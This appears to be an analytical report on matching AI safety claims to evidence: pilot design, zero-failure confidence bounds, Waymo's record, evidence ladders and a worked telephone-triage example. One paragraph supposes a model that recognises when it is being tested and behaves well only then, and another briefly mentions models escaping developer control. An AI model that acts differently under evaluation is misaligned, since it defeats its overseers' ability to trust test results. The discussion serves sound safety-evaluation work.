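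The draft also bears on the worry that pilots become permanent without anyone deciding they should. Utah's agreements last 12 months, and Doctronic may request only one extension of up to a year. The Utah Department of Commerce presents these trials as a way to gather data before making permanent changes. However, the state posted the draft, meant for the 2027 legislative session, only seven weeks after Nolla's launch. Utah's legislature normally meets from January to March, so it could vote well before Nolla's pilot ends in October. Legislators would then be making a deliberate decision, but without most of the results.

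### Separate gates for risk and value

If customers like a pilot service and it saves money, managers may treat an unresolved safety question as a detail and expand the service anyway. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (Srivastava, November 2026) proposes two gates that a system must pass separately before it expands. The risk gate requires that the remaining risk be acceptable, and the value gate requires enough evidence that the system does more good than the existing process. A large projected saving can't make up for a failure at the risk gate.

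Both gates apply to a particular scope, which includes the system's authority, supervision, volume and users. Evidence from one scope can carry over to a larger volume only within limits and with a stated justification, and it never carries over to greater authority or weaker supervision.

Srivastava illustrates the problem of volume with an invented company whose AI handles 300 cases a day in a pilot. Suppose 1% of its actions are unsafe, each one that gets through costs $200, and the company will tolerate losses of $300,000 a year. Without any checks, the expected annual loss in the pilot is:

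300 × 365 × 0.01 × $200 = $219,000

The pilot would pass even if its reviewers caught no unsafe actions. The company then wants to handle 1,644 cases a day, which would raise the expected loss to about $1.2 million. Reviewers would then have to stop 75% of the unsafe actions. They can check 600 cases a day and catch 85% of the unsafe ones they see, so they would stop only 0.85 × 600 ÷ 1,644, or about 31%. The company would have to hire more reviewers or stay below about 921 cases a day.

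The method also requires the company to test the 85% figure by planting unsafe cases in live work and counting how many the reviewers catch. The company can then claim only a cautious estimate based on that count. This directly addresses the problem of tired reviewers, and Utah could ask for the same test of the physicians who check AI prescriptions.

Applied strictly, the rule on authority would prevent Nolla from using its first 100 patients to justify unsupervised prescribing for everyone. But if a system needed evidence from a higher level of authority before being granted that level, it could never advance. Srivastava avoids this problem by separating permission to start a limited pilot from permission to expand, and making the first easier to get. Nolla's second stage makes sense as a new limited pilot, with a few hundred patients and a physician reviewing every decision within a day.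 Its results could then inform a decision about wider use.

Srivastava's examples are synthetic, and the thresholds still need testing in real organisations. A company could also keep a pilot running indefinitely under the proposal, because the usual outcome when evidence is insufficient is to extend the pilot with constraints. An expiry date like Utah's would force the company to produce the missing evidence or stop.

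## How much data a numerical safety claim needs

A pilot can have no failures and still leave the true failure rate uncertain. The uncertainty depends mainly on how many cases the pilot covered, so a developer can calculate in advance which numerical claims a result with no failures would support.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose an assistant gives a harmful answer in a fraction p of conversations, and that conversations are independent. The chance that n conversations contain no harmful answer is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 10%, the chance of seeing no harmful answers in 29 conversations would be 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%. Because this is below 5%, a tester who sees no harmful answers in 29 conversations can reject a failure rate of 10% or more with 95% confidence.

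The upper confidence bound is the highest failure rate that the data don't rule out in this way. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Srivastava lists the number of clean trials needed for the first three limits below, and the formula reproduces them. It gives 0.098 for 29 trials, just under 0.10, and 0.0009997 for 2,995 trials.

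| Claimed limit on the failure rate | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 |

Nolla's acne pilot in Utah loosens supervision after 100 patients and again after 500. If physicians found no bad prescriptions among the first 100 patients, the upper bound on the rate of bad prescriptions would be about 3%, so the AI might still prescribe badly for as many as 1 patient in 34. After 500 patients with no bad prescriptions, the bound would be about 0.6%. Only the last 400 of those patients could count toward a claim about prescriptions the AI issued before any physician saw them, so the bound for that claim would be 0.75%.

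Pieces Technologies advertised fewer than one severe error per 100,000. If that meant per summary, supporting the claim would require a careful reviewer to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. At five minutes each, the review would take 25,000 hours.

### Failures seen and failures missed

One failure doesn't ruin a test, but it raises the bound. The tester now needs the failure rate at which the chance of seeing no failures or one is 5%:

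(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

For large n, the solution is about 4.7/n. The same method extends to more failures.

| Failures seen | Upper bound | Bound after 500 patients | Trials needed for a limit of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 0.6% | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 0.9% | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 1.3% | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 2.1% | 10,500 |

A single severe error would therefore raise the requirement for Pieces' claim from about 300,000 summaries to about 474,000.

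These figures assume that reviewers notice every error. If they catch only a fraction d of errors, the bound applies only to the errors they would catch, and the tester has to divide it by d to bound the total error rate. With a 60% detection rate, the 0.6% bound after 500 patients with no observed errors becomes 0.6% ÷ 0.6 = 1%.

The detection rate is also an estimate. If reviewers caught 12 of 20 planted errors, they might catch as few as 39% of errors overall (the lower 95% bound), and the 1% would become 1.5%. If they caught 60 of 100, the 1.5% would fall to about 1.2%. Planting more errors can therefore strengthen a claim without adding patients. Each of these results combines two 95% bounds, either of which could be wrong, so the guaranteed confidence falls to 90%.

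### Driverless cars and the 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied the zero-failure formula to driverless cars. Human drivers in the US had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

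Estimating the death rate to within 20%, instead of only putting a limit on it, would take about 8.8 billion miles and 96 deaths. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million injury-free miles would be enough to show that self-driving cars match human drivers on that measure. Kalra and Paddock note that carmakers sometimes use a 50% confidence level for components, and at that level the 275 million miles would fall to about 64 million.

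The report concluded that companies could not drive far enough to settle the question before offering the cars to the public. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has since driven about that far while serving the public. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. That is slightly less than 275 million miles but slightly more than the 267 million that the formula gives for the 2015 human rate, which RAND testimony put at 1.12 deaths per 100 million miles.

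Waymos were involved in fatal crashes during those miles. In January 2025, a speeding vehicle hit a line of stopped cars in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and a passenger in another car died. NBC Bay Area's Bigad Shaban reported that nobody was blaming the Waymo. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a turning Waymo, landed in the path of another car and died. A third person died in August 2026, after the period Waymo's figures cover. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that a car in Dallas struck the man and knocked him into a Waymo.

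The human death rate includes deaths regardless of who caused them, so leaving out the first two deaths in crashes involving a Waymo because the Waymo seemed blameless would bias the comparison. With two deaths, the required distance rises to about 578 million miles. Counting both slightly disadvantages Waymo, since a death in a multi-vehicle crash counts once in the national rate but would count against every fleet involved.

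Waymo makes no separate claim about deaths because, it says, it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. It does claim 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, or about 3 crashes instead of 58. Waymo was less careful in a September 2026 announcement, which said that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries. That number is Waymo's estimate of the injury crashes it avoided, and it depends on an adjustment for unreported human crashes. Even if each crash would have injured somebody, the estimate could be too high, so "at least" is not justified.

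Outside researchers have found a similar pattern in less data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles and found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). In Austin it found 4% more, but from a small sample. The institute could not calculate rates for other companies because they don't publish their mileage. China's Apollo Go announced 118 million driverless miles in February 2026, but its crash rate can't be calculated either because, as Understanding AI notes, the Chinese government publishes no crash data.

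### Where the formula breaks

Lorenzo Strigini, who studies software reliability, defended RAND's reasoning in a mailing-list exchange reproduced by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. But he pointed out that it assumes that the system and the way people use it stay the same, and that the record of accident-free driving is the only evidence. Waymo's record doesn't meet the first assumption, because it pools miles from many software versions. The company argues that splitting the miles by version would leave too few for a useful comparison, and that its separate safety case covers each release.

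The formula also requires independent trials, and test items are often related. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, tested a method for finding faulty components in a simulated decision-making system. In 3,456,000 simulated episodes, the method never identified a healthy component as faulty. Because the episodes concerned only 20 separate components, Zhu and Chang used n = 20 and reported an upper bound of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate. Dividing 3 by the number of episodes would suggest a rate below one in a million.

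The same problem arises when a clinic counts messages instead of patients. Suppose 100 patients each send an assistant 20 messages, and none of the 2,000 replies is harmful. Replies to one patient tend to succeed or fail together because they concern the same illness and medicines. A common rough correction is to divide the number of replies by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number per patient and r is the correlation between them. If r is 0.2, the 2,000 replies count as about 417 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.15% to about 0.7%.

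The formula also doesn't hold for attackers, because they look for the inputs that fail. Suppose a model's safeguards fail on one prompt in a million. A developer who tried 300,000 random prompts would probably see no failures and could claim a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 for random prompts. But an attacker who finds one prompt that works can reuse it and share it. Srivastava adds that attackers also change how many attempts they make in response to a system and its controls, so misuse results hold only for the effort and version tested.

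Conditions can also change after the test. In the same study, Zhu and Chang set up a monitor at one level of customer demand and ran it on fault-free data. It raised no alarms in 15 batches at that level, but 29 alarms in 30 batches at two other levels. They treat such an alarm as a reason to collect new reference data, because the old results no longer describe the system's surroundings.

Waymo's published crash reductions don't support a claim about freeway driving, because the human crash rates it uses for comparison leave out freeways. In November 2026, California ordered the company to stop driving on the state's freeways because of an "imminent hazard", after its cars encountered construction zones on Highway 101 (KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026)). A claim limited to city streets also depends on the cars staying on them. In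 October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not qualified for freeways onto the same highway, where it stopped in a lane. Another driver trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below.

A large sample can be worth much less if the model recognises when it is being tested. Suppose it recognises 90% of the test cases and always behaves well in those. Then only 300 of 3,000 clean results are evidence of how it ordinarily behaves, and the upper bound on its failure rate is 1% instead of 0.1%. If it recognises every test, no number of clean results helps. The developer usually doesn't know what share of the tests the model recognises, so it can't confidently correct for this.

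The last problem is deciding when to stop after seeing the results. Suppose a system's true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, and its developer wants to claim a lower rate. With a fixed plan of 3,000 trials and no failures allowed, the system has a 5% chance of passing by luck. But suppose the developer responds to one failure by extending the test to 4,700 trials, and to a second by extending it to 6,300. Each trial count comes from the table above, but the system now has three chances to pass, which raises its overall chance of passing to about 9%. The developer should set the number of trials and permitted failures beforehand, or use a method designed for repeated checks. It may also repair a fault and start again, but the new version needs a full set of new trials.

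### Combining a pilot with earlier evidence

Developers usually know something about a system before they pilot it. Bayesian methods let them include that knowledge as a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible failure rates. The pilot's results then raise the probability of the rates that fit the data and lower the probability of the others.

Suppose a clinic's AI assistant made no errors on 2,000 cases in a silent trial, and then none with 500 patients in a pilot. The table shows the upper limit that the true failure rate falls below with 95% probability, assuming every failure rate was equally likely before the trials. This limit depends on how much each silent case counts relative to a pilot case.

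| Weight of a silent case | Equivalent clean pilot cases | 95% limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 0.60% |
| One-fifth | 900 | 0.33% |
| Full | 2,500 | 0.12% |

The weight is a judgement about how similar the two settings are, including the patients, the software version and the definition of an error. Clean results in both stages don't confirm that full weight is right, because a pilot of 500 could easily miss a failure rate several times higher than 0.12%. The judgement can be badly wrong. The Toronto kidney model did well on stored images but no better than chance on live ones, so anyone who had given the stored images full weight would have needed many live scans to outweigh them.

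A prior can also include evidence that isn't a count of cases, such as a review of the design. Suppose engineers are 90% sure before a pilot that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000. How much 500 clean cases add depends on what they think the rate would be if they were wrong:

- If the alternative is 1 in 100, their confidence rises above 99.9%, because a system that poor would almost certainly have failed during the pilot.
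- If the alternative is 1 in 1,000, their confidence rises to only 94%.
- If the alternative is 1 in 50,000, their confidence stays at about 90%.

The pilot readily exposes a gross fault but can barely distinguish a very rare failure from a slightly less rare one. In the third case, nearly all the support for the claim comes from the engineers' initial judgement. A developer that publishes a Bayesian figure should therefore also publish the prior, the weights and the result calculated without the earlier evidence. It should choose the prior before the pilot, because someone who has seen the results can pick a prior that produces almost any answer.

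### Claims that no feasible pilot can support directly

Comparative claims about rare harm usually need far more cases than a pilot can provide. Surgeons removing gallbladders cause a major bile duct injury in about 3 of every 1,000 operations. A randomised trial would need about 15,600 operations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that AI halves this rate, at the usual 5% significance level. To support a claim that an assistant causes fewer than one death per million patients, a company would have to follow 3 million patients without it causing a death, and by then the assistant would already be in general use.

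A developer can sometimes support a low rate of harm with less data by testing each step that leads to it. For example, 3,000 clean outputs support an error rate below 1 in 1,000. If reviewers also catch all 59 planted errors, they probably miss fewer than 1 in 20. Multiplying the two gives a limit of 1 in 20,000 for errors that get past the reviewers. Showing that limit directly would take 60,000 clean outputs. The combined confidence is at least 90%, provided that the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones.

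Multiplying the failure rates of several safeguards can understate how often they all fail. If one safeguard fails 10% of the time and another 20%, multiplying gives a 2% rate of both failing. Srivastava points out that without evidence of independence, the rate could be as high as 10%, because every case that defeats the first safeguard may also defeat the second. A developer who multiplies several such rates can get a tiny number that depends almost entirely on the assumption of independence.

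No number of clean trials can support a claim of "never" or "zero risk", because the upper bound on the risk always stays above zero. Developers also can't ethically run direct trials of whether a model could help terrorists kill thousands of people or escape its developer's control. An ordinary pilot with 500 users and no catastrophe would rule out only rates above 0.6% per user, and 0.6% is far too high to be reassuring. Any lower figure has to come from other evidence, such as capability tests and attacks on the safeguards, and from assumptions that the developer should state next to the number.

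## Rules that match wording to evidence

A statistical bound limits the number in a safety claim, but not the words around it. "Fewer than 1 in 100" could describe scripted calls or real patients, and either the developer or an outsider could have done the counting. Since late 2025, researchers have proposed several rules for matching a claim's wording to its evidence. The general aim has wide support. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) analysed papers on AI ethics and AI safety, and found that about three-quarters of the papers in each field included the theme that safety claims must be backed by evidence to have authority. The proposed rules are largely untested, and they differ on what kind of evidence counts and who has to check it.

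### One ladder for every system

*The Evidence Ladder* (2025) begins by objecting that people must prove an AI system harmed them, while its vendor rarely has to prove that it works. One example is Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested at his home because of a mistaken facial recognition match. The paper proposes five levels of evidence.

| Level | Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
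| 1 | The developer's own tests, and success stories | Whether the system works for real people in varied conditions |
| 2 | Simulations and checks on past cases | Long-term behaviour, side effects and how users adapt |
| 3 | Independent audit or peer review | How the system behaves inside real institutions |
| 4 | Monitored field trial that can be reversed | Whether the results hold in other regions, periods and communities |
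| 5 | Certification by a regulator or standards body, with continuing review | Nothing listed, since review continues |

A second table sets the minimum level for each use, based on how much harm a wrong decision could do and how hard it would be to reverse.

| Stakes | Examples | Minimum level |
|---|---|---|
| Low, reversible | Product recommendations | 1 or 2 |
| Medium, reversible | Sorting customer service requests | 2 or 3 |
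| High, partly reversible | Screening job applicants, clinic triage that staff can override | 3, plus a level 4 pilot |
| High, hard to reverse | Welfare eligibility, grading, police alerts | A level 4 pilot, then 5 |

Developers would publish their current level and their plan for reaching the next one. They would also report who took part in the tests and who was missing.

Level 3 fits awkwardly between levels 2 and 4 because it concerns who did the checking, while they concern where the system ran. If a vendor runs a careful field trial but never lets an outsider examine it, it is unclear under the ladder whether that vendor is at level 4 or level 2. The ladder also has no separate level for shadow deployment.

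*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a paper on AI that diagnoses and repairs faults in online services, sets out a stricter scale, in which a claim may never go beyond the highest stage that somebody has evaluated. The stages run from stored data through replays of past incidents, closed test environments and shadow mode to small, reversible changes in a live service. Evidence counts only for the component evaluated. If a company uses an AI system's data collector in live operations but has tested its diagnoses only on past incidents, its claims about the diagnoses may cover only past incidents. Under this rule, Epic could not have cited its sepsis model's wide adoption as evidence of the model's accuracy.

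Zhao and colleagues also graded the evidence for 22 systems built on language models. Fourteen only advised human operators, six could investigate faults but change nothing, and two could make changes. One of those two had evidence from a user study and the other from tests in interactive environments. Neither had a controlled comparison of outcomes in a live service, so under the rule neither developer could claim that its system shortens outages.

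A claim can match the stage of its evidence and still overstate the result. Zhao and colleagues cite a benchmark of 500 service failures on which accuracy was 76.0% when scorers required only the name of the failed service, 61.5% when they required a correct causal path, and 20.7% when they required the complete set of root causes. All three figures come from the same stage, so the rule alone would not stop a developer from advertising that its system "finds the cause 76% of the time".

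Other ladders restrict particular words. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026) describes an AI agent that analyses brain-imaging data and limits the wording of its own conclusions. The agent can call an initial association only an "exploratory signal". It cannot call a result "externally validated" without support from another dataset, or "mechanistic" without evidence about causes or about what its measurements mean. A system could climb several levels without collecting the kind of evidence that "mechanistic" requires.

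### Different evidence for different claims

The clinical review *Clinical AI Beyond Development* pairs each type of study with the claims it can and cannot support. The table below simplifies its scheme.

| Type of study | What it can support | What it cannot establish by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Test on the developer's stored data | Initial performance on those data | Performance elsewhere, or safe routine use |
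| Test at other sites or later dates | Whether performance varies between settings or over time | Safe routine use |
| Silent trial | How the model behaves locally, in real time | How clinicians and the AI affect each other in routine care |
| Monitoring in live use | That monitoring can detect problems | That one way of monitoring gives better outcomes than another |
| Study of staffing, training or governance | What helps or hinders oversight | Whether patients are safe |

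The reviewers call this table a heuristic. It has no row for randomised trials, and the 18 studies they reviewed included no prospective trials of an intervention. A hospital could therefore use the table to reject a claim that an AI tool improves survival, but not to learn what kind of study could support such a claim.

For safety claims about mental health chatbots, the severity of a failure matters as much as the type of study. In *What Evidence Should a Safety Claim Require?*, Whitmer, McAlister and Huberty (2026) object to vendors who market a single benchmark score as proof of safety. Chatbot failures range from a cold reply to knowingly enabling harm. The researchers propose four categories of severity and four types of evidence, from internal testing to real-world deployment. A vendor would have to specify which category its claim covers and have evidence suited to that category.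 They also propose gathering the evidence in an order that keeps people at risk away from unvalidated systems.

Suppose a chatbot passes 97 of 100 test conversations, but only five of the 100 involve a user in immediate danger. Even if it passes all five, its failure rate in such conversations could be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence, so the 97% score is very weak evidence of how often the most serious failures happen.

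The evidence a developer should provide also depends on the tool's purpose. *Responsible Evaluation of AI for Mental Health* (2026) recommends that tools meant to treat people have evidence of benefit, safety and acceptability, ideally from prospective or randomised studies. Early evaluations can support a claim that an approach is feasible, but not a clinical claim.

Mukundan and colleagues propose a "Validity Case", in which an institution justifies in writing each claim it relies on when it makes decisions about people. This includes claims that a screen or an office routine conveys without anyone writing them down. An assessor then reaches one of four findings:

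- The claim has no defensible meaning, so the institution must reword or withdraw it.
- The claim is meaningful but the evidence is too weak, so the institution must gather more, narrow the use or stop relying on the claim.
- The evidence supports a limited use, and the institution may rely on the claim only for that.
- The evidence contradicts the claim or one of its main assumptions, so the institution must suspend the use and reconsider past decisions.

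They illustrate this with an employer whose model predicts which applicants would stay for a year. Managers read a low score as a sign of poor diligence. The forecast may be accurate, but people also leave because of working conditions or better offers, so it doesn't measure diligence. Repeating the forecast in more offices would move it to a more realistic stage but would not fix this problem. The assessor would make the managers withdraw their judgement about character, and would not allow automatic rejection until the employer had evidence about the full range of applicants and the effects of the policy.

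### Who has checked the evidence

Srivastava's method, R-BED, records who produced the evidence separately from what it shows. It gives each claim one of four statuses: supported, refuted, unresolved or not applicable. "Supported" applies only to the population, version, period and conditions tested. For a claim about a failure rate, the company must set the highest tolerable rate before the test. The claim is supported only if the upper confidence bound on the failure rate is no higher than that limit.

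In an invented example, an AI agent handles refunds, and a separate check should block any refund above a limit. The company will tolerate a 10% failure rate during a restricted pilot. No oversized refund goes through in 25 deliberate attempts, but the upper bound on the failure rate is 13.7%, so the claim is unresolved, though many companies would have advertised this result as a perfect record. The company then adds a stronger check, and an independent reviewer makes 60 attempts. None succeeds, and the upper bound is 6.0%, so the claim is supported. Srivastava uses two-sided intervals here, which give slightly higher bounds than the zero-failure rule.

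A separate scale records independence:

- I0: the team that builds or runs the system
- I1: a separate team in the same reporting line
- I2: an independent part of the organisation with its own reporting line
- I3: an outside party with no commercial stake in the result

If a failure could cause severe or irreversible harm, I0 evidence alone is not enough, and the person who approves the system must not be its evaluator or business owner. Srivastava notes that independent evidence can still be wrong.

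Vishwarupe and colleagues, at Oxford, address evidence that outsiders cannot inspect. They want NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, to sort the safety claims in its papers into three tiers:

- If the researchers publish the test questions, code, scoring rules and model version, the claim has full support.
- If publication would be dangerous but a confidential panel can examine the material, the claim has strong but qualified support.
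- If even a confidential panel can't examine it, the researchers may mention the claim as context. They may not use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold, that its safeguards are adequate or that its release is justified.

One of their hypothetical claims is that 90 days of monitoring in live use showed no escalation of incidents. This claim falls in the third tier, so it cannot justify a release. The same evidence would rank near the top of a ladder based only on realism.

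Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that even if the details of a biological weapons test must stay secret, reviewers can assess them confidentially, as research ethics boards already do with patient data. They say a claim that cannot pass even a confidential review should be narrowed. They accept that qualified reviewers are few and that some have ties to the companies. Reviewers would have to withdraw if they had worked with the company's researchers in the past five years. The trial panel would have five to seven members and handle at most five papers per conference cycle.

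The proposal covers conference papers, but companies also make strong claims in system cards and launch announcements, which NeurIPS does not review. A company could avoid the rule by making its claims in those documents instead. Vishwarupe and colleagues expect companies to keep submitting papers because peer review gives a claim more authority, but a customer reading an advertisement may not know whether anyone reviewed its claims.

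### Where the proposals disagree

| Proposal | Form | What limits the claim | Effect of higher stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Evidence Ladder* | One ladder | Level reached | Higher minimum level |
| Zhao and colleagues | One ladder | Highest stage evaluated for that component | More authority requires stronger evidence |
| *Clinical AI Beyond Development* | Table of study types | Study design | None |
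| Whitmer and colleagues | Matrix | Severity of failure and type of evidence | Evidence must suit each severity category |
| Srivastava | Status for each claim | Preset threshold, version and conditions | The developer's own evidence is not enough |
| Vishwarupe and colleagues | Three tiers | Who can inspect the evidence | Only consequential claims are covered |
| Mukundan and colleagues | Written case for each claim | Fit between claim, evidence and setting | Closer and more independent review |

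Giving a whole product one evidence level is easier to explain to a buyer, but a product can be at several levels at once, just as a drug can be on sale for one illness and in trials for another. Grading each claim separately solves this and is only slightly more complicated, as long as a broad claim gets the level of the least-supported claim it depends on.

Independence and disclosure work better as separate conditions than as steps on the ladder. A developer can run a realistic pilot in secret or open a laboratory test to everyone, and a reader who sees only a combined level can't tell which it did.

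Separating descriptive claims from normative ones resolves part of the disagreement about stakes. The claim "The system made no errors in 300 trials" needs the same evidence whether the system recommends music or sends ambulances. The evidence needed for "The system is safe enough" depends on how the system is used, because an error rate that is tolerable in a music service could be intolerable in an ambulance service. Higher stakes should therefore raise the bar for calling a system safe or ready and for deploying it, but they are no reason to stop a developer from accurately reporting a small test.

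### A telephone triage assistant at each stage

*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (Li, 2026) proposes that researchers who use AI publish each supported claim together with the stronger claim that their evidence does not support. For example, researchers whose robotic laboratory makes a target material could report that result, but should add that it doesn't show the material is new or ready for use.

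The same pairing can apply to a safety claim at every stage. Suppose a regional health service builds an assistant for its medical helpline that asks callers about their symptoms and advises them to go to hospital, see a doctor or stay at home. The assistant "misses" an emergency when it gives less urgent advice to someone who needed hospital care at once. All the figures in this example are invented.

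| Stage | What the service observed | Permitted | Not yet permitted | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Actors made 1,000 scripted emergency calls, and the assistant missed 2 | "Version 2.3 missed 2 of 1,000 emergencies that actors performed from scripts." | "Version 2.3 rarely misses an emergency among our callers." | Results on real calls, checked against hospital records |
| Shadow deployment | The assistant listened to 20,000 calls that nurses handled. Of 800 emergencies, it would have missed 12, and the nurses missed 16 | "Listening to calls handled by nurses, version 2.3 would have recognised 788 of 800 emergencies." | "Version 2.3 handles emergency calls as well as a nurse." | Calls in which the assistant asks the questions |
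| Pilot with a nurse on every call | 3,000 adults called, with 120 emergencies. The assistant missed 6, and the nurses corrected them all | "With a nurse listening to every call, version 2.3 advised 3,000 adults. The nurses corrected 6 missed emergencies." | "Version 2.3 can answer calls without a nurse." | A pilot in which nurses review calls only afterwards |
| Pilot with a nurse's review within 15 minutes | 6,000 adults called, with 240 emergencies. The assistant missed 5, and nurses rang those callers back | "Version 2.3 recognised 235 of 240 emergencies by itself. A nurse reviewed every call within 15 minutes." | "Version 2.3 is as safe as a nurse." | A randomised comparison with nurses |
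| General use for one year | 400,000 adults called. Among the 90% with hospital records, the assistant missed 288 of 14,400 emergencies | "In its first year, version 2.3 recognised 98% of emergencies among adult callers whose hospital records we could check." | "Our assistant recognises 98% of emergencies." | Results for later versions, children and callers without records |

Actors with a script know which symptoms matter and describe them when asked, but real callers may not. Mukundan and colleagues cite a randomised study in which 1,298 people worked through ten medical scenarios. Those who used an AI chatbot identified the relevant conditions less accurately than those who used their normal resources, although the models did well when tested alone. Some people left out information or did not follow good advice, and the models misinterpreted what others wrote, which are problems that a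 test without callers cannot find.

In the shadow deployment, the assistant missed fewer emergencies than the nurses, but the service still should not claim that the assistant handles calls as well as they do, because the nurses chose the questions and the assistant only interpreted the answers. If it had run the calls itself, it might not have asked about the pain in a caller's arm. The service should also report how many callers without emergencies the assistant would have sent to hospital, since an assistant that sent everyone would miss no emergencies.

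Suppose the service had decided before the pilots to tolerate missing at most 5% of emergencies. Six misses in 120 is 5%, but the upper bound is about 10%, so by Srivastava's rule the claim would be unresolved. A missed emergency can kill, so the service could not loosen supervision on that result alone. It would first need evidence that a nurse's review within 15 minutes catches missed emergencies in time. The pilot with later review, which had 5 misses in 240, would then support the claim, because its upper bound is below 5%.

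The service could have anticipated this problem. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives a formula for calculating, before an evaluation begins, whether it can be large enough to support the intended claim. With 120 emergencies, the service could claim a miss rate below 5% only if the assistant missed no more than one. An advertised comparison with nurses would need far more calls. If the assistant and the nurses both miss 2% of emergencies, ruling out a miss rate of 3% or more for the assistant would take about 2,400 emergencies in each group, or about 60,000 calls.

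The proposals also lead to different conclusions about the finished table. Under the rule of Zhao and colleagues, each permitted sentence is acceptable because it claims nothing beyond the stage that produced it. For triage that staff can override, *The Evidence Ladder* requires both a pilot and an independent audit. Nobody outside the health service has examined the assistant, so under this rule it should not be in use at all, despite a year of good results.

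Some developers already write about their own products in this way. *From Proposal to Verified Effect* (Creadore, 2026) describes Praxa, software that controls what AI agents are allowed to do. Praxa passed all 1,027 of its unit tests. In a small trial of whether an added reliability layer helped agents finish tasks, the agents succeeded in 17 of 36 attempts both with and without it. Creadore says the evidence does not establish production safety or any benefit to users. These claims are modest, but readers can't check the unit test results because the detailed records are not public, and nobody independent has repeated the tests.

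### When a permission lapses

Permission to make a claim should end when the evidence no longer describes the system in use. The health service may keep saying that version 2.3 recognised 235 of 240 emergencies in a pilot, because that will always be true. But once version 2.4 is answering calls, the same sentence in an advertisement will mislead callers about the service they are getting.

Srivastava ties each piece of evidence to a named configuration, including the model, prompts, tools, permissions and safeguards. The developer records which components the evidence depends on and how strongly. When a component changes, a table determines what happens to the evidence:

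| Size of the change | Evidence that depends critically on the component | Evidence that depends on it moderately | Evidence that hardly depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | A person checks that it still holds | Still counts | Still counts |
| Minor | The developer repeats the test | A person checks that it still holds | Still counts |
| Major | No longer counts | The developer repeats the test | A person checks that it still holds |

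A major update to the triage assistant's language model would invalidate the evidence that the assistant recognises emergencies, so that claim would become unresolved. The record of how quickly nurses ring people back might still be valid. A minor update would require a retest by a deadline. Until then, the old results could support the current service but not an expansion to another region.

These settings are illustrative, and the table has a gap. A long series of small patches could change the assistant substantially without triggering a retest of evidence that depends only moderately on the patched component. Srivastava acknowledges this and suggests limiting accumulated changes. Evidence can also expire by date. In the example schedule, the most dangerous and least well-controlled uses need a new authorisation at least every 90 days.

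An easier approach is to compare each version with the one before. Lee and colleagues list "at least as safe as the previous deployed version" as a type of claim for cases where nobody can quantify absolute safety. This can hide a slow decline in safety. If each test is too small to detect a 5% increase in the rate of missed emergencies, 20 such increases could go unnoticed and multiply the rate by about 2.7. Comparing every version with a fixed reference, such as version 2.3, would make the decline easier to see.

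Since 2022, US law has let medical device manufacturers plan for updates by submitting a "predetermined change control plan" to the FDA with a device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will test them and what risks they could bring. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer may make those changes without a new application. The triage service could adopt a similar plan for its claims. The plan might allow retraining on regional accents if the new version passes a test on a fixed set of recorded emergencies. The claim about those recordings would then carry over to the new version. Extending the service to children would fall outside the plan.

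A claim can also lapse while the software stays the same:

- **New use.** Advice for children needs its own evidence, even if the service changes nothing except the age limit. Mukundan and colleagues would require a new assessment for a new patient population or workflow.
- **Wider scale.** A few nurses can review every call within 15 minutes when there are 6,000 calls, but perhaps not when there are 400,000. If the reviews slow down, the evidence from the pilot no longer applies.
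- **Drift.** Callers and diseases change. A new infection might begin with symptoms that the assistant treats as a cold.

Overall accuracy can fail to reveal drift. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* describes studies in which the data changed in clinically important ways but average performance did not change markedly. In another study, a model's risk estimates became less accurate while its ability to rank patients stayed fairly stable. The triage service would therefore need to track callers' ages, languages and symptoms as well as missed emergencies.

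When such a signal appears, the system may have to move back a stage. Zhao and colleagues would return an AI system to shadow mode if its unsupported actions increased or the data it relied on changed. It would stay there until new tests justified restoring its authority. On the helpline, nurses would take the calls again while the assistant listened.

### Speed, generality and box-ticking

The most practical objection is that models change faster than the stages can be completed. A test, a silent trial, two pilots and a year of use could take more than two years, and a developer may replace the model several times in that period. *The Evidence Ladder* answers a related worry about innovation by pointing out that new medicines and aircraft also go through staged tests, but this doesn't answer the objection about speed, because a medicine stays the same during its trial.

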